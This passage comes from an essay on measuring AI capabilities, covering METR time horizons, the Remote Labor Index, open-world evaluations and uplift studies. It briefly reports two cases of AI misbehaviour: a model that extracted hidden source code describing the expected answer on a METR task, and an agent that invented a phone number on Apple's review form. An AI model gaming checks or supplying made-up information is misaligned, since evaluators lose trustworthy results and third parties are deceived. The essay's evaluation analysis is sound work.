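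The new benchmarks also resembled the old ones. All of them were text questions whose answers software or a language model could grade, and few involved acting over many steps. Predicting whether a model will answer an unfamiliar exam question correctly is easier than predicting whether it can run an office for a week.

### What good tests would not fix

The faults that Bean and colleagues found would disappear if every narrow test had a clear definition, representative items and almost no uncertainty. These faults come from poor test design and would do just as much harm to a single broad test, whose questions can also be unrepresentative.

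It would still be hard to choose weights for combining narrow tests into a single number. A broad test has weights too, because its makers decide how many questions to include on each subject. Splitting it into narrow tests makes these choices visible and lets users replace them with their own. Users who keep the scores separate don't need weights until a decision requires them to trade one ability off against another.

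Even good narrow tests cannot show how a model's abilities work together. This loss comes from the splitting itself, and it is likely to be largest in long jobs, where errors can build up and the model has many chances to correct them or make them worse. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that the loss is modest for single questions that draw on several abilities. To find out how large it is for long jobs, evaluators have to test at least some of those jobs whole.

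Better tests of tact or spatial reasoning would fill some gaps in coverage, if evaluators were willing to pay for human judges. Other gaps remain because even broad tests leave out future uses. Evaluators can only predict how a model will do in those, and general demand scales are a promising way to make these predictions as long as the new uses resemble the questions the scales are based on.

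## Tests of whole jobs and open-ended work

Testing ten steps separately can't show how often a model will finish a job that requires all ten, so several groups of researchers now give models the whole job. Some use programming tasks that take people hours or freelance projects that a client once paid for. Others have an AI agent work on the real internet. These tests resemble work more than an exam does, but a metrologist would still ask which quantity each result measures.

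### Human working time as a scale

METR measures a model by its time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimates a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. That is how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

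To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who average about five years' experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable time, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

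The contractors know nothing about the project beforehand. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would need less time.

The model attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions. With logarithms to base 2, the probability of success is

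P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting software picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks that closely resemble one another get less weight, so each of 16 variants counts a quarter as much as a task with no variants.

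This is the formula of item response theory, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it. CAISI and Epoch AI infer difficulty from the models' results.

### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

Take a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7. For P to be 0.8, the exponential term must be 1/4, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, which is 1.386. Then

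log₂ 60 − log₂ t = 1.386 / 0.7 = 1.98

t = 60 / 2^1.98 ≈ 15 minutes

The 80% horizon is thus about a quarter of the 50% horizon. The same curve gives the chance of success at other lengths.

| Task length in human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

The 99% horizon would be about 38 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised may care about the 99% horizon more than any other number.

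The ranking of two models can depend on the probability chosen. A second invented model with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.5 has an 80% horizon of 13 minutes, so it ranks above the first model at 50% but below it at 80%. A time horizon is therefore incomplete without its probability, just as a matcher's error rate is incomplete without its threshold.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

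### What moves the number

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the measurand is the horizon for this kind of task only. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the work had highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks. Raji and colleagues found that GLUE also lacked such a definition.

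METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, often a factor of two in both directions. It put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, but the figure fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the 15% or so of tasks that are public. The difference came from a handful of research tasks about optimising something, a type of work at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised that handful.

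The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, which would make the horizons too long. These last two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows how far they cancel.

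The growth trend in time horizons is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If all the task lengths are wrong by the same proportion, the ratios between them are still correct, so the doubling time is unaffected. This reasoning would fail if stronger professionals had tended to take the harder tasks, because the error would then grow with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test that and asked METR for the data.

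A different human baseline produces a different scale. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses another set of tasks, and a language model estimated how long they would take a median AI researcher working without AI. METR let people use language models on some of its research tasks, which shortens the human times and therefore the models' horizons. In early 2026 the WeirdML horizons were almost four times as long as METR's. Horizons on the two scales can't be compared directly, though this doesn't make either set wrong.

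Even on one scale, equal multiples of a time horizon are not equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* drops METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Although human working time is a ratio quantity, like length, the ability people infer from it need not be.

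The shape of the curve can also make a model's horizon fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A capable model that sometimes fails very easy tasks gets a shallower curve, which extends further into long task lengths, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Perrier's condition for a scale of capability was that a more capable model never gets a lower value, but here a strictly better record did. The effect was substantial only for Opus 4.6, which was closest to the edge of the task set, and METR found other reasonable curves that are less sensitive to easy tasks.

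Finally, someone has to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) began to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR does not count that as a solution, and its reviewers check suspicious runs by hand. But a rule about which shortcuts are legitimate is part of the definition of the measurand, and the rule matters more as models get better at finding shortcuts.

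### Where the tasks run out

By early 2026 the leading models were approaching the end of METR's scale. Of its 228 tasks, 31 took people eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. In May METR added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Horizons beyond that point are mostly extrapolated from the curve.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The rest of its title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete is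 doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the original paper.

Longer tasks make the human baseline more expensive. Timing three people on a week-long task takes three weeks of skilled labour, and some of them will fail or give up. Evaluators will therefore have to rely more on estimates of task length, which are rough. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

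The November update also includes tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. But the measurand "useful to METR's staff" depends on the staff as well as the designs. Other evaluators might have found some of the designs useful, so one would have to measure how far judges agree before comparing models on such a task.

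### Freelance projects and a professional's result

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the share of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting.

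The measurand here is easy to state, and it is partly specified by the market, since someone wanted each project enough to pay for it. That is not true of most exam questions. If the projects are treated as a sample of similar ones, the standard uncertainty is about 3.2 percentage points for the 2026 score and 1.0 for the 2025 score, so chance cannot explain the rise.

Different choices would have produced different scores. The index counts completed projects, but it could instead measure the share of fees earned. An agent that succeeds at ten $100 projects and fails at one $5,000 project completes 91% of the projects but earns only 17% of the fees. The standard also depends on the freelancer, since a mediocre logo is easier to match than a brilliant one. Judges' errors matter most when scores are low. If judges had wrongly accepted even one bad result in a hundred in 2025, those errors alone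 would have produced a large part of the 2.5% score. As agents improve, more of their work will be close to the professional's standard, where judges are most likely to disagree.

In 2025, AI systems looked far more capable on narrow tests than on whole jobs. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in the scheme of ten human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues published that year, but the best agent failed at 39 out of 40 freelance projects. By July 2026, AI systems had almost no room left to improve on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks but still had plenty on the freelance projects.

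The gaps between models also differ from test to test. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Fable 5.2 had a modest five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra, 174 to 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, in Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score.

These results may be less contradictory than they look. If every project had ten steps, failures were independent, and one failure ruined the project, an agent that passed each step 86% of the time would complete about 22% of projects, and one that passed 92% of the time would complete about 43%. A six-point lead on steps would thus become a lead of about 20 points on projects. The 2025 result of 2.5% corresponds to about 69% per step. Real projects do not have ten equal and independent steps, but the illustration shows how steady progress on individual steps can look like a sudden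 jump in completed projects. It also shows that neither the step rate nor the project rate gives the true size of the improvement.

### One agent, one app

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest toward testing work as a whole. An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting with live services or customers. People may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA. The evaluators then read the agent's logs instead of relying on a score. Earlier examples include a small shop that Claude ran for Anthropic and Andon Labs with real money, and a C compiler that Claude agents wrote at a cost of about $20,000.

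In their own first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. Writing the code was the smaller part of the job. The agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass Apple's review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

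The logs recorded behavior that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent invented a phone number for the review form and, without being asked, changed its approach to use fewer tokens (the pieces of text that determine the cost). Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the experiment four weeks before they published, because app stores may soon have to handle many automated submissions.

One success is good evidence that an agent can do a task but weak evidence of how often it will, because even an agent with a 5% success rate could produce one. Evaluators would need about 96 independent runs to estimate a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, which would cost roughly $96,000 for the app and almost $2 million for the compiler.

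Open-world evaluations are hard to repeat for reasons besides cost. The live internet changes, and next year's agent may find a published account of how this year's agent did the job. Human helpers also differ in how readily they step in. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that two groups running nominally the same evaluation may get incomparable results, and that differences between runs can exceed differences between agents, so these evaluations cannot cleanly rank models. They accept this limitation for the sake of realism, because standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unlike real work.

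Whether the app was published is closer to what the VIM calls a nominal property than to a quantity, so the experiment should be reported as a description with a yes or no result. Such an experiment is still useful. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, and nobody can investigate reliability before seeing at least one success. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators specify the construct, record every intervention, release the logs and report costs. Evaluators should also report success rates for a given budget when they can afford to.

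The boundary between these tests and benchmarks depends partly on who grades the work. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long knowledge-work tasks, for expert reviewers to grade by hand. People often quote results from GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model grades the same tasks. Approval by an expert and approval by a language model are different measurands, and only a comparison of the two can show whether one can substitute for the other.

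### What people achieve with a model

People do much of their work with AI, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure how well they work with it. An uplift study compares what people achieve using a model to what they achieve under a reference condition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives an internet search as an example of this "status quo". Metrologists are starting to write rules for this kind of test. NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

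A small trial illustrates both the method and what its result refers to. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, which was to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and eight hours of active working time. With Fable 5, people reached after roughly 4.4 hours the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight. That is a speed-up of

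8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Because people were assigned at random, the groups could differ in skill only by chance, and because the task was fixed, people couldn't save the easy work for the better model. METR describes the study as a pilot. The factor of 1.8 comes from a single task and could be quite different for another script, and even more so for another kind of research.

The reference condition is part of the measurand. This trial compared two models, so it does not measure how much either one helps compared with working alone. The size of the gain also depends on how it is expressed. Progress on an optimisation task usually slows as the easy improvements run out, so a small difference in the final result can correspond to hours of work. If METR had compared the speed of the finished scripts after eight hours, it might have reported a much smaller ratio from the same data.

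A heavily redacted METR study in the news that month found that AI might be accelerating AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America. That figure covers a whole company's research, including choosing projects and waiting for experiments to finish. A person who works 1.8 times as fast on one script does not make the company 1.8 times as fast, so the two figures don't support each other just because they are close.

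Uplift also depends on the people as much as on the model. A beginner may gain a great deal from a model that an expert finds useless, and the same model's uplift will shrink if the reference condition improves. This makes uplift an awkward measure for a ministry that wants to know how capable a model is. But an employer deciding whether to buy the model, or a government worried about what amateurs could do with it, often wants to know how much it changes what people achieve.

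### Agreement about order, disagreement about level

Tests of whole jobs avoid the loss that comes from splitting jobs into parts, but they have more definitional uncertainty. The diameter of the bore in the machinist's workshop was uncertain by a fraction of a per cent, whereas a time horizon can change by a factor of two depending on the tasks and by a similar factor depending on the human baseline. When horizons double about every four months, a factor of two amounts to four months of progress. That uncertainty is tolerable in a forecast but too large for a contract.

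The time horizon agrees well with indices built from benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found a close fit with Epoch's index. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) used a similar combined score, which explained 97.7% of the variance in METR's horizons among 14 models that reason before answering. Donahue predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos, but the prediction was hard to check because METR's tasks stop being reliable at around that length. Some of the agreement arises because newer models are better at everything. Both measures also lean towards tasks whose answers software can check. Still, two differently constructed measures rank the models in much the same order, which is the kind of evidence Regnault looked for.

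Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, so a record score on the index does not show that a model can do the job. This result does not contradict the index itself, which only places models relative to one another and does not define a score that corresponds to an employee's standard. It would contradict the index if a model with a low score had done Epoch's work better than the leaders.

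The agents METR tested also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Kapoor and colleagues found in a survey that agents stay coherent through long coding tasks but remain brittle when operating a computer by looking at the screen, where time horizons are 10 to 100 times shorter than for text.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR horizons predicted from index scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because METR did not measure the predicted horizons, which are extrapolations, and because a company's internal tasks are not a sample from METR's task set, so some of the difference comes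 from comparing different measurands. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, which is too large to attribute to the choice of curve. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, no fixed correction will convert a horizon on tidy tasks into one for a company's own work.
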